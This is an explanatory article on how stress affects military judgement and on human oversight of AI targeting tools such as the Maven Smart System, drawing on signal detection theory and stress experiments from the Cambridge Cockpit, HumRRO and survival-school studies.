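# Military decision-making under stress: the experimental evidence and human oversight of AI

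## Human judgement in the military use of AI: terms and basic measures

Military decision-making under stress is a subject in applied psychology that covers how soldiers, operators and commanders perceive, judge and choose under operational stress. Operational stress is the combined load of threat, time pressure, sleep loss, physical strain and uncertainty on people in military operations. Armed forces now use AI to find, rank and attack targets, and they rely on people to catch the software's errors. Much of the evidence on how well people can do this under operational stress comes from experiments.

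### The Maven Smart System

The most prominent current case is the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform that US forces used in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and its main contractor is the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes how it works. The platform puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. Computer-vision models label possible targets in live video and mark each with a yellow box. The user selects a box, compares the available means of striking the target by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the effect, all in the same program. A large language model,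 so far Anthropic's Claude, lets analysts ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

AI attracts militaries because it lets a small staff work quickly. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a celebrated Iraq war cell that had more than 2,000. In the campaign against Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a serving US Air Force officer.

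### The claim that a human decides

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the US command responsible for the war, said in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (DefenseScoop). This claim is partly institutional, meaning that a particular person holds the authority and no missile is launched without that person's order. Orders and logs can show whether this is true. The claim is also psychological, because approval is a decision only if the person takes in the evidence, can tell a sound recommendation from a bad one and would refuse the bad one. An experimenter can test this by planting wrong recommendations among right ones and counting how many of the wrong ones the person approves.

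*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports such a test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet saw ten aircraft, for 7 or 10 seconds each, and judged from the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, the cadet then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could keep or change the first answer. The researchers made some recommendations wrong so they could count how often cadets followed bad advice (automation bias) and how often they rejected good advice. The cadets were filling in a survey for a small amount of course credit. The time limit put them under some pressure, but nobody was tired or afraid, so applying the results to combat would require further evidence.

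A commentary in War on the Rocks divides a day by 1,000 strikes and gets roughly 86 seconds per decision. The same calculation for the whole 38-day campaign gives a little over four minutes. Both figures are rates of output and don't measure how long anyone spent reviewing a file, since teams work in parallel and planners had drawn up first-day targets before the war began. Still, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, as saying that the time available for review is "exceedingly small". Witnesses before Congress went further in September, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

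Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that presents, ranks or recommends options and leaves the decision to a person. Human-machine teaming is a broader term for any arrangement in which people and partly autonomous machines share a task and depend on each other's work, such as a pilot flying alongside uncrewed aircraft. Human oversight means that a person monitors a machine's output and can approve, correct or stop it. National rules on the use of force commonly require some version of it. A machine with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person intervenes. The difference matters most when the person is slow, distracted or asleep, because only the machine with a human on the loop will then fire. Automated air defences can complete an engagement without any human action, but only within limits that people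 set beforehand.

### The stages of a decision

A decision to attack has several stages. A person or machine detects an object, identifies it and judges the threat it poses. A commander chooses what to do, and people check the choice before and after acting. In practice, people return to earlier stages and skip others, but the division is useful because a machine can be involved at any stage, and the relevant human weakness differs at each one.

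Machines now do most of the work of detection. According to CSIS, some drones in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock and nobody ever watched the footage, so computer vision should often be compared with no human review at all. An analyst can reject a yellow box that the software has drawn by mistake, but an object it has failed to mark is much harder to notice. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at a command post in Port Shuaiba, Kuwait. The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press account of the Army's inquiry, reports that radar did not detect the drone and no alarm sounded. About 20 minutes earlier, the all-clear had been announced over a loudspeaker, and the soldiers had taken off their protective gear.

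Identification failed at Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. Two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school there and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The US targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The same newspaper's *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reported that an analyst had noted changes to the site in 2019, but in a tool with no link to that database, and that later reviewers of the same building did not update the entry either. The old classification was fed into Maven, which included the site among its recommended first-day targets. Some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir says that it is not responsible for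 the underlying data and that no evidence puts its software at fault. All of this rests on unnamed officials, and the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November.

Judging the threat means assessing what the object could do next and what its crew intends. A truck may be carrying supplies, or it may be a launcher on its way to a firing point. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to pick out top-priority targets, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). A priority list already contains a judgement of threat and value, so a person who starts at the top has accepted part of that judgement before examining the first target.

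At the stage of choice, Maven ranks the aircraft and weapons that could make the strike. British doctrine divides the human role between a legal adviser, who says whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser, who says whether it should. The War on the Rocks commentary warns of a "triage trap" at this stage, in which software determines which options a commander sees. Preparing lists of proposed targets used to take staff hours. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, people in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times. Some of the time saved was clerical, but some may have allowed a person to notice that something was wrong, and nobody has published a measurement of how much.

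Checking is the stage most easily dropped under pressure, because a strike can go ahead without it. In recent years, specialists in civilian harm had routinely reviewed targets, though this was not required. The Los Angeles Times reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of the Pentagon's units of these specialists before the war. The team at the command that ran the Iran campaign shrank from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Software can also help with checking. After Minab, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, emphasised the check after the strike, telling O'Connor that a force that never assesses the effects of its strikes cannot know whether its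 tools make things better or worse.

The term "in the loop" therefore describes a single stage of a system better than the whole system. With Maven, a person approves each strike but not each stretch of video in which the software found nothing.

### Signal detection theory

Anyone who sorts objects into targets and non-targets can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is calling a non-target a target, as at Minab, and a miss is failing to call a target a target, as at Port Shuaiba. A hit is correctly calling a target a target. The hit rate H is the share of targets that the observer calls targets, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of non-targets that the observer calls targets. The miss rate is 1 − H.

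Percentage correct is a poor substitute for these two rates. In the practice rounds of their experiment, Kahn and colleagues found that cadets got 77% right on average and civilians of similar age and education 52%, where guessing would give 50%. But we can't tell from the 77% whether the cadets' errors were mostly firing on friends or mostly sparing enemies, and the difference matters a good deal to an army.

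Signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted from radar engineering, separates how well an observer can tell the two classes apart from how ready the observer is to say "target". Suppose that every object gives the observer some amount of evidence for "target". Targets give more on average, but the amount varies from case to case, so that the evidence from non-targets and from targets forms two overlapping bell curves. The observer sets a cut-off and says "target" whenever the evidence exceeds it. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them:

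d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into standard-deviation units on the bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means H equals F, so the observer's answers carry no information. The value of c is negative when the observer leans towards answering "target" and positive when the observer leans against it.

An analyst with H = 0.90 and F = 0.20 has z(H) = 1.28 and z(F) = −0.84, so d′ = 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 and c = −½(1.28 − 0.84) = −0.22. The analyst separates the classes fairly well and leans towards answering "target".

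An analyst's criterion can change while the images, training and eyesight stay the same. The analyst then becomes more or less willing to say "target", perhaps because of an order or a frightening night. The table shows the effect of such changes for 1,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets, with d′ fixed at 2.12.

| Criterion c | Hit rate H | False-alarm rate F | Targets missed (of 100) | Non-targets called targets (of 900) |
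|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.60 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 5 | 290 |
| −0.22 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 10 | 180 |
| +0.22 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 20 | 90 |
| +0.60 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 32 | 43 |

Moving the criterion from −0.22 to +0.22 spares 90 non-targets but misses 10 more enemies. No setting of the criterion reduces both kinds of error. Only a higher d′ does that, through a better sensor, a longer look or more skill. At c = −0.22 the analyst correctly identifies nine targets in ten, but two thirds of the objects on the resulting list are non-targets because targets are so much rarer than non-targets.

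Where should the criterion sit? If correct answers cost nothing, the expected cost of errors is lowest at

c = (1/d′) × ln[(non-targets × cost of a false alarm) / (targets × cost of a miss)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. With nine non-targets to each target and equal costs, c comes out slightly above 1, and the analyst would miss about half the enemies. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, c is 0. The costs come from law, ethics and the military situation, and psychology cannot supply them. It can measure where people actually put the criterion and whether stress shifts it. That matters for the remedy. If frightened soldiers shoot more civilians because d′ has fallen, they need better information or more time. If c has moved, orders and training are the more promising place to start.

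The formulas assume that both curves have the same width, and they break down when an observer makes no errors of one kind, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite (researchers then apply a small correction). A larger difficulty is that they require knowing the truth about every object, including those the observer passed over. An experimenter knows this by design. In war, the record mostly covers what forces attacked, so H and F cannot be calculated from 13,000 strikes. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in an earlier campaign in Somalia, which gives some reason for doubt but does not provide a false-alarm rate.

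The same arithmetic can be used to measure the effect of human review. Suppose the software flags objects with H = 0.90 and F = 0.20, and a reviewer with the same rates approves or rejects each flag. If their errors are independent, a non-target gets through both with probability 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, so the 180 false alarms in the example fall to 36. Missed targets rise from 10 to 19, and d′ for the pair is about 2.63. If the reviewer approves every flag, the error rates are the same as for the software alone, even though a human is still in the loop. Independence is also an optimistic assumption. A reviewer who consults the same outdated database entry as the software will tend to repeat its mistake, however carefully they read. A fresh satellite image of the site would raise d′ more than a second reading of the file.

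## How military decisions are studied by experiment

In an experiment, the researcher changes one condition, such as the time available, holds the rest fixed and compares people's decisions. The researcher assigns people to conditions at random, so that on average the groups differ in nothing else. Few studies of military decisions fully meet this standard, because no commander will choose at random which soldiers to send into danger. Researchers therefore use a range of methods, which the table lists roughly in order of realism.

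| Method | What the researcher varies | What the researcher records | What the method cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey or conjoint experiment | Features of a written description | Choices and ratings | What the same person would do on duty |
| Laboratory task | One condition, such as noise or a time limit | Hits, false alarms, response times | Whether the effect survives training, teamwork and real consequences |
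| Simulated command post or weapon station | Workload, time, quality of the machine's advice | The same, plus workload ratings and eye movements | Behaviour in real danger |
| Wargame | Rules, information and tools on each side | Moves, plans, outcomes | The effect of a single cause, since every game unfolds differently |
| Field study during hard training | Very little, since the course supplies the stress | Test scores, heart rate and hormones before, during and after | Whether cold, hunger, sleep loss or fear did the damage |
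| Interview about a real incident | Nothing | Remembered cues, options and reasons | How often such errors happen, and what causes them |

In a conjoint experiment, respondents see two descriptions side by side, such as two targeting systems, and pick one. The researcher randomly assigns each feature, for example the system's accuracy and whether a person must approve each strike. Because the features vary independently, the researcher can estimate the effect of one by averaging over the others. If respondents pick 60% of the systems that require approval and 40% of those that don't, requiring approval raises the chance that a system is picked by 20 percentage points. The method is inexpensive and works with large samples, but it measures stated preferences, and an officer who says he prefers human approval may still approve every strike when he is tired.

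In simulations, participants perform a task instead of responding to a description. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had participants in Australia decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled the objects on screen.

Wargames often simplify the physical setting so that players make more decisions. *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)* (Hung, Hare and colleagues, 2022) describes a US Army research game in which teams of people and AI agents fight each other over a network. The designers left out local terrain to give players more frequent choices about cooperation and deception. They compared how often people took each action in different types of game. However, players on a team influence each other, so ten games with eight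 players each yield ten independent results, not eighty.

Field studies have to make up for their lack of control with careful comparison. Leach and Ansell, whose work the British magazine The Psychologist summarised, tested 14 RAF crew on a winter survival exercise and compared them with both colleagues at base and their own earlier scores. The earlier scores help show whether the crew were weaker to begin with, and the colleagues' scores help show whether anyone would have done worse on a repeat of the test. At the far end of the table is the critical decision method, in which an interviewer takes an expert step by step through one difficult incident. This is often the only way to learn about a real engagement, though people tend to tidy up their reasons for a choice once they know the outcome.

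### The Cambridge Cockpit

According to HFES, the American society for human-factors research, wartime work at Cambridge included some of the earliest experiments on how equipment should suit its users. Rolfe's *Two Cambridge Inventors* recounts how that work came to include fatigue. In 1940 the Royal Air Force was losing aircraft because pilots were tired, and it expected its fighters to fly much longer missions. Frederic Bartlett, Cambridge's first professor of experimental psychology, thought existing fatigue tests were too simple, because they had people repeat one muscular or mental act and recorded how their output declined. A pilot has to coordinate many acts, and Bartlett wanted to see how that coordination deteriorates.

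His colleague Kenneth Craik built a mechanical calculating device into the front end of a Spitfire so that he could record how a pilot flying on instruments worked the controls, for hours if necessary. He had considered the Link Trainer, the standard flight simulator of the time, but its air-driven mechanism did not let him record performance in enough detail.

The first report, in December 1940, found that tired pilots made more control movements than fresh ones, misjudged their size and made them at the wrong moment. They fixed on one instrument and let the others drift far outside the range they would normally tolerate. They overlooked signals at the edge of their attention, such as a falling fuel gauge. They were unaware that their standards had slipped, and when they did notice errors they tended to blame the apparatus. A person in this state is therefore a poor judge of whether he is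 fit to continue. In terms of signal detection theory, which psychologists did not yet have, a tired pilot needed more evidence before he would act, which could mean a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity or both.

Field data then seemed to contradict the laboratory findings. Bloor (2025), in *The Cambridge Cockpit and the Paradoxes of Fatigue, 1940–1977*, describes a study of real landing accidents in which fatigue appeared to make almost no practical difference. The Cambridge group replied that operational conditions masked fatigue without removing it. This is plausible, because accident records count only the failures that ended in an accident, and a pilot may fly poorly for hours and still concentrate hard enough to land. But if real conditions can hide the effect, its size in the laboratory does not predict the accident rate.

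The MRC Applied Psychology Unit's *Progress Report* (1946) summarises the wider programme that grew from this work at Cambridge. The Unit's staff came to focus on "display", the signals a machine presents, and "control", the levers and switches the operator works in response. They argued that a machine designed without regard to what ordinary operators do well is bound to cause fatigue and accidents. Anyone investigating a bad decision should therefore examine the equipment as well as the person.

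### Soldiers who believed they were in danger

The Cockpit pilots were tired but in no danger. In the 1950s, psychologists at the Human Resources Research Office (HumRRO), a US Army contractor, tried to add danger. They began with 300 front-line infantrymen from the Korean War whom interviewers had identified as either extremely effective or extremely ineffective in battle. The effective men tended to be more intelligent and socially mature and to come from more stable families. To test this pattern on soldiers under controlled stress, the team set out to imitate combat.

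*Human Psychophysiological Response to Stress* (Berkun, Bialek and Berry, 1959) describes three failed attempts to cause stress in soldiers. In the first, soldiers marched 12 miles, slept little and fired at pop-up targets while small charges exploded about 10 yards away, but they showed no sign of stress. In the second, soldiers crossed rope bridges about 60 feet up while live rounds passed overhead, and most said they had enjoyed it. In the third, one group endured three days and nights of harassment with cold rations and little sleep while a control group played cards and read. The two groups' test scores did not differ, and the control group was if anything more upset. The researchers concluded that soldiers do not believe the Army would expose them to real harm outside combat.

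The researchers stopped copying the sights and sounds of battle and staged accidents instead. In one deception, a soldier sat alone at a radio post in a canyon, reporting aircraft. He knew that artillery was firing in a neighbouring area. After about 25 minutes he overheard radio messages about misplaced shells, and hidden TNT charges began to explode near him. His transmitter then seemed to fail. A voice told him that nobody knew his exact position and that a helicopter could fetch him only if he repaired the set and sent a signal. In fact the researchers could hear him through a hidden wire, and a demolitions expert was watching him from the canyon rim. Control soldiers had to repair the same radio without the apparent shelling. Some believed they needed it to continue the exercise, others to obtain food and water.

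Of the 29 men who believed that shells were falling, 10 left their posts and ran, while none of the 40 controls did. If this belief had made no difference, the chance that all ten who ran would come from the threatened group is about 6 in 100,000. Among those who stayed, average repair times matched the controls', but the times varied more from man to man on three of four measures. The ten who ran did not necessarily decide badly, because a man who thinks that shells are landing around him by mistake, and that his rescuers have lost him, has some reason to leave.

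In a second deception, a soldier in a bunker connected some coloured wires and threw a switch, and a five-pound charge went off in the canyon below. A recorded voice asked if he had done the wiring right, then told him that a man was badly hurt and that he must telephone for help. The telephone was dead, and the instructions for repairing it contained the timed tasks. Although the 28 men in this group had more reason to hurry, they started the repair later than the 20 who thought they were taking a test, and took longer to follow a wiring diagram and rewire a panel. The groups did not differ on a simple reaction to a light. One of the deceived men could not get a panel's screws out and never thought of using the screwdriver on the shelf beside the set.

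Other soldiers heard that their aircraft was about to crash-land, or that a forest fire or radioactive material was approaching. These 1959 figures were preliminary, and *Experimental studies of psychological stress in man* (Berkun, Bialek and colleagues, 1962) gave the full account. The canyon study's design is also weak because the team dropped three threatened soldiers and seven controls who said they had seen through the deception, and such exclusions partly undo random assignment. Hilton Bialek, one of the researchers, conceded that following instructions and wiring a panel cover only part of the behaviour that matters in combat. Neither task required soldiers to distinguish targets from non-targets.

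### Why ethics review rules out the deceptions

None of these soldiers had agreed to take part. The team argued that a warning would have ruined the surprise and that volunteers would have been an unrepresentative sample. As precautions, it used only men in the Army's two highest categories of physical and mental fitness, monitored them throughout and had a psychologist explain the deception to each man on the spot. Interviewers saw every man again a week or two later and found no lasting ill effects. This is weak evidence of safety, because the interviewers belonged to the team that had staged the deception and a recruit may not feel free to complain.

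By the 1970s, professional bodies, the US government and the Army itself required informed consent, meaning that participants know the purpose and procedure, agree freely and can withdraw at any time. Kubala and Warnick (1979), in *A Review of Selected Literature on Stresses Affecting Soldiers in Combat*, used the false artillery accident as their example of what researchers could no longer do, although they worked for HumRRO themselves. They saw no easy solution, because a soldier who knows the purpose of the experiment also knows that he is safe, so the threat no longer causes stress. Only an apparent accident would make the threat believable again, and staging one violates informed consent.

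Requiring consent also means that participants are volunteers, who probably tolerate stress better than most people, so the results will tend to understate its effects. Kubala and Warnick found that researchers had mostly resorted to loud noise and to impossible tasks that participants believed other people could manage. They doubted that either feels much like fear of death. Studying hard training partly avoids these problems, because trainees would face the cold, hunger and exhaustion with or without a researcher present.

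### Measures of performance and stress

Accuracy and response time need to be interpreted together, because most people can answer faster by being less careful. Readers of a study that reports only speed may therefore mistake haste for skill. A machine that halves the time per target improves decisions only if the hit rate doesn't fall and the false alarm rate doesn't rise.

Workload ratings ask people how much effort and time pressure they felt, usually just after the task. They are easy to collect, but people don't always report strain accurately. In the canyon study, soldiers chose a word to describe how they felt, on a scale from 1 (best) to 11 (worst). The threatened men averaged 8.2 and the controls 7.1, a difference too small to be statistically reliable, although a third of the threatened group had run away. The controls had been camping in the heat and dust, which may have raised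 their scores.

Bodily measures of stress do not rely on people to report it honestly. According to an article from a US Navy laboratory, published by the Naval Submarine League, sensors such as heart-rate electrodes record continuously and can yield thousands of data points in one training session. Cortisol, a hormone that raises blood sugar in preparation for an emergency, can be measured in blood, urine or saliva. It peaks about 20 to 40 minutes after a stressful event and may start to rise beforehand, so a sample is a poor measure of stress at the moment of decision.

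None of these signals is specific to fear; exercise also raises the heart rate, for example. HumRRO's researchers counted eosinophils, white blood cells that become scarcer under stress, and found a drop in 15 of 16 men who believed they had caused the explosion. To test whether exertion could explain the drop, they had six people who knew the purpose, including one of the researchers, exercise to exhaustion for half an hour. Their counts rose at first and fell only some hours later, so exertion could not account for the early drop in the bunker.

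Eye trackers record where a person looks and for how long. They could show whether a reviewer looked at the newest satellite image of a site before approving a strike, though not whether the reviewer understood it.

Because each measure can mislead, the HumRRO team used a combination of signs to judge whether a situation was stressful: observers thought it was, the soldiers said it was, their behaviour changed, and so did their blood or urine. The behavioural sign needs care because, if a situation counts as stressful only when performance changes, no study can find that people perform well under stress.

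### Threats to validity

Cadets and recruits are much easier to get for experiments than experienced officers. Berkun (1964), in *Performance Decrement under Psychological Stress*, found that more experienced soldiers did better than trainees when they believed in the danger and worse when there was none, perhaps because they saw little point in exerting themselves over a routine repair. Researchers therefore cannot correct for experience by assuming it adds a fixed amount of skill, and a study of trainees in a calm room could mislead them even about whether experienced soldiers would do better or worse. The West Point cadets in Kahn and colleagues' experiment are a reasonable sample for learning how people new to a tool treat its advice, but a weaker guide to how a commander with twenty years' service would treat it.

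Small studies can easily miss serious effects. Suppose that stress raises the share of people who approve a bad recommendation from 20% to 30%. A study with 30 people in each group and one decision per person would detect this increase only about one time in seven. An 80% chance of detecting it would require nearly 300 people per group. Having each person make several decisions helps, but ten answers from one person provide less information than one answer from each of ten people. Pooling small studies would also help, but only if their tests were similar, and NATO's aerospace research body, AGARD (1989), complained that psychological testing of aircrew varied widely between member countries.

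A null result from a small sample is often weak evidence. If exactly 20% of each group of 30 approved the bad recommendation, the data would still be compatible with a true difference of up to about 20 points in either direction. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found no significant effect of the software's labels, and sensibly confined the finding to simple scenes in which people trust their own eyes. They also suggested that some of the ethical worry about such software is premature. To judge that claim, a reader would want to know how large an effect the experiment could have missed.

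Experimenters usually plant far more errors than a working system would make, because sessions would otherwise take too long. Watching someone respond to 20 bad recommendations takes about 67 cases if 30% are bad, or 11 minutes at ten seconds each. If 1% are bad, it takes 2,000 cases and more than five hours. But participants who meet errors this often soon learn to look for them, while an operator whose system has been right for a month has learned not to. Experiments of this kind therefore probably overstate how many errors people would catch in service.

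Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause, which field data rarely do. In the bunker study, all three groups had the same isolation, the same dead telephone and the same repair task, but differed in why the telephone mattered. The slower work therefore came from the belief that a man was hurt, not from the awkward equipment. Real incidents lack such comparisons. The outdated database entry and the loss of civilian-harm specialists may both have contributed to the strike at Minab, but one case cannot show which correction would have prevented it. In an experiment, a researcher can give two groups of reviewers the same outdated file, allow one group a minute and the other ten, and count how many in each notice the problem.

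## What threat and time pressure do to judgement

Time pressure and threat often occur together in combat. Time pressure limits how much information a person can examine, and threat changes how the person uses the available time.

Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how much a deadline reduces accuracy. In the simplest model, every second of looking adds the same amount of independent evidence, so sensitivity (d′) grows with the square root of viewing time. An analyst who reaches a d′ of 2.12 with a full look would reach 2.12/√2, or 1.50, in half the time. With the criterion at the midpoint, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate would each rise from about 14% to 23%. Evidence from real images doesn't accumulate this steadily. An analyst may see most of what matters in the first second, or may have to wait ten minutes for someone to walk out of a building.

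### The acute stress response

Driskell and Johnston, in *Stress Exposure Training*, define stress as a process in which a person perceives that the demands of a situation exceed his resources, with harmful effects on body, mind or behaviour. Because stress depends on this perception, two soldiers under the same fire may respond differently. Psychologists say that people in a demanding situation are in a challenge state if they believe they can cope and a threat state if they believe they can't. According to *Decisions Under Distress*, the heart and blood vessels respond more efficiently in a challenge state, and people are more inclined to approach the problem than to withdraw from it.

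*Acute Stress Impacts Executive‐Social Function* (2026) outlines two pathways through which the body then responds. The fast one runs through the sympathetic nervous system, which makes the adrenal glands release adrenaline and noradrenaline. Within seconds the heart beats harder and breathing quickens. The slow one starts in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. The hypothalamus signals the pituitary gland, which signals the adrenal glands to release cortisol. Cortisol peaks much later, so the fast response is the main influence on a gunner who fires within a minute of the first alarm, while both responses influence a commander several hours into a battle.

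These chemical changes affect the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that supports planning and working memory. Working memory holds a few items in mind while a person uses them, such as a grid reference he is finding on a map. High turnover of noradrenaline and dopamine in this region impairs working memory in rats, monkeys and humans, according to *Stress-Induced Deficits in Working Memory and Visuo-Constructive Abilities in Special Operations Soldiers* (Morgan, Doran and colleagues, 2006).

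### Narrowed attention

In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that emotional arousal reduces the number of cues a person uses at one time, starting with the least important. At moderate arousal the lost cues are mostly distractions, so performance may improve. As arousal rises further, the person starts to miss cues that the task requires. Performance therefore declines at lower levels of stress on tasks that combine many cues than on tasks with one or two central cues.

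A frightened drone operator may keep the crosshairs on a truck as well as ever, or better, but fail to see a family walk into the corner of the picture. An experimenter who measured only tracking would wrongly conclude that stress had done no harm.

An operator looking for vehicles can fail to read an old date on a satellite image, even when the date is in the middle of the image. Whether a cue is central depends on what the person expects to matter, and a box that software has drawn around one object probably influences that expectation.

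Driskell and Johnston list later findings that fit Easterbrook's proposal. People under stress react more slowly to peripheral cues, search for less information and stick more rigidly to one approach. They also lose sight of the team's task and help each other less, so a colleague is less likely to point out a cue that someone has missed. However, fatigue also narrowed attention in the Cambridge Cockpit, so the fact that an operator overlooked something does not by itself show whether fear or fatigue was responsible.

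### Choosing before looking at all the options

In a 1987 paper, the psychologist Giora Keinan separated threat from time pressure by setting no time limit. He had 101 students solve decision problems on a computer, which recorded the order in which they examined the alternatives. Some worked under a threat they could control, some under a threat they could not control, and the rest under no threat.

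Both threatened groups were more likely to answer before they had considered every alternative, and they scanned the alternatives less systematically. Whether they could control the threat made no difference. Participants' scanning patterns also correlated with whether they answered correctly, but Keinan did not assign those patterns at random, so people who scan badly may simply be worse at such problems.

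Keinan's students had no deadline, so a lack of time does not explain why they stopped early. A rule that gives a reviewer two minutes per target does not ensure that a frightened reviewer will use them. But deciding early can be sensible in battle, where looking for longer may give the enemy time to fire. The students gained no such advantage by stopping, so the experiment shows a change in how people search, but not how often that change would be a mistake in combat.

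### The survival-school studies

The US military sends personnel at high risk of capture to survival school, where they learn to evade an enemy and resist interrogation. After classroom lessons and several days of evasion in the wild, instructors hold them in a mock prisoner-of-war camp. The psychiatrist Charles Morgan and his colleagues ran several studies of stress during these courses.

Morgan, Southwick and colleagues (2013), in *Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events*, describe the interrogation. About 12 hours after entering the camp, each trainee spends about 30 minutes alone in a lit room with an instructor he doesn't know. He must keep eye contact and bend his knees to stay lower than the instructor. If he doesn't, the instructor may slap him, punch him in the abdomen or slam him into a wall. Noradrenaline and cortisol rise higher than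 they do in people landing on an aircraft carrier at night for the first time. Like the soldiers in HumRRO's failed combat imitations, survival-school trainees know they are on a course, but the blows, the hunger and the lack of sleep are real.

In their 2006 study, Morgan and colleagues randomly assigned 184 Special Operations soldiers to take a drawing test before, during or after the stressful phase. In the test, the Rey-Osterrieth complex figure, people copy an intricate line drawing and later redraw it from memory. Soldiers tested during the stress did significantly worse at both parts than those tested before or after, who scored normally. The copying result is more surprising, because the drawing was still in front of them. They copied it piece by piece and seemed to lose the overall structure, which is worrying for any job that involves combining separate reports into one picture.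 The normal scores afterwards suggest that the impairment passes quickly.

Soldiers who dissociated, feeling detached from themselves or their surroundings, had poorer recall during the stress. A prior tendency to dissociate and a history of traumatic stress both predicted impairment.

*High intensity stress elicits robust cortisol increases* reports a similar result from Belgium. Researchers randomly assigned 27 Special Forces candidates to a harsh mock captivity or to a control condition. The 13 in captivity had much higher cortisol and did worse on the drawing test and on a test of repeating strings of digits. The sample is small, however.

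A soldier with a strong hormonal response to stress may still be performing well. *A systematic review of resilient performance in defence and security settings* summarises a 2001 survival-school study of 44 soldiers, in which instructors scored how clearly trainees thought under interrogation. Those with a larger cortisol response tended to score higher (r = 0.45), as did those who released more neuropeptide Y, another chemical involved in the stress response (r = 0.58). Perhaps these soldiers were putting in more effort. A commander who used a cortisol reading to decide whom to relieve of duty could remove the wrong person.

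### Remembering a face after interrogation

Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues (2004), in *Accuracy of eyewitness memory for persons encountered*, tested whether trainees could recognise their interrogator afterwards. Nearly seven in ten trainees who underwent high-stress interrogation identified the wrong person, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Resource* (2025). Trainees who were absolutely certain were no more accurate than those who expressed some doubt.

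People often misidentify strangers even when calm, so measuring the harm from stress requires comparing high stress with low stress. Deffenbacher, Bornstein and colleagues (2004) pooled such comparisons in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effects of High Stress on Eyewitness Memory* and found that high stress modestly reduced accuracy, with an average effect size of −0.31 both for identifying people and for recalling details. Stress did more to stop witnesses from recognising a culprit who was in the line-up than to make them accuse someone when he was absent.

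The timing of stress also matters. According to *The effects of stress on eyewitness memory*, researchers broadly agree that stress during recall impairs memory. They disagree about stress during the event itself, which mostly impairs memory in eyewitness studies but has less consistent effects in basic research with simpler material such as word lists.

The 2013 study tested how easily later information can change such memories. About 36 hours after interrogation, trainees looked at nine photographs, none of which showed anyone who had interrogated them. Of 158 trainees in the control group, 84 (53%) wrongly picked someone. A researcher had visited another 85 trainees in their cells about an hour after the interrogation, shown them a photograph of a different man and, without claiming that he was the interrogator, asked whether their interrogator had given them food or a blanket. Of this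 group, 77 (91%) wrongly picked someone, and 65 of the 77 chose the man the researcher had shown them.

Wording alone could also create a false memory. Among trainees given a questionnaire that assumed there had been a telephone in the room, 98% reported one, compared with 10% of controls. For a weapon, the figures were 27% and 3%. Since everyone had been through the same ordeal, these comparisons show the effect of misinformation, not stress. The groups varied greatly in size because class sizes did, so differences between classes may have contributed a little, but they are unlikely to explain gaps this large. If an inquiry into a bad strike shows an operator the video before asking what she saw, her account may describe the video instead of what she saw at the time.

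### What the meta-analyses found

A 2016 meta-analysis by Grant Shields and colleagues pooled experiments on acute stress and executive functions, the mental processes that control attention and behaviour. Stress impaired working memory and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch when the task or rules change. It also made people worse at ignoring irrelevant information, but it improved response inhibition, their ability to hold back an action they were strongly inclined to take.

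The last two results depend on how researchers classify the tests. In *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, Dang (2017) argued that Shields's team had put several tests in the wrong category, which would leave the effect on inhibition unsettled. In *Response*, Shields (2017) replied that the categories followed earlier research and that Dang's alternative had little support. Neither side disputed that stress can impair working memory. It would be premature to expect frightened soldiers to be better at holding their fire, because that involves much more than suppressing a keystroke.

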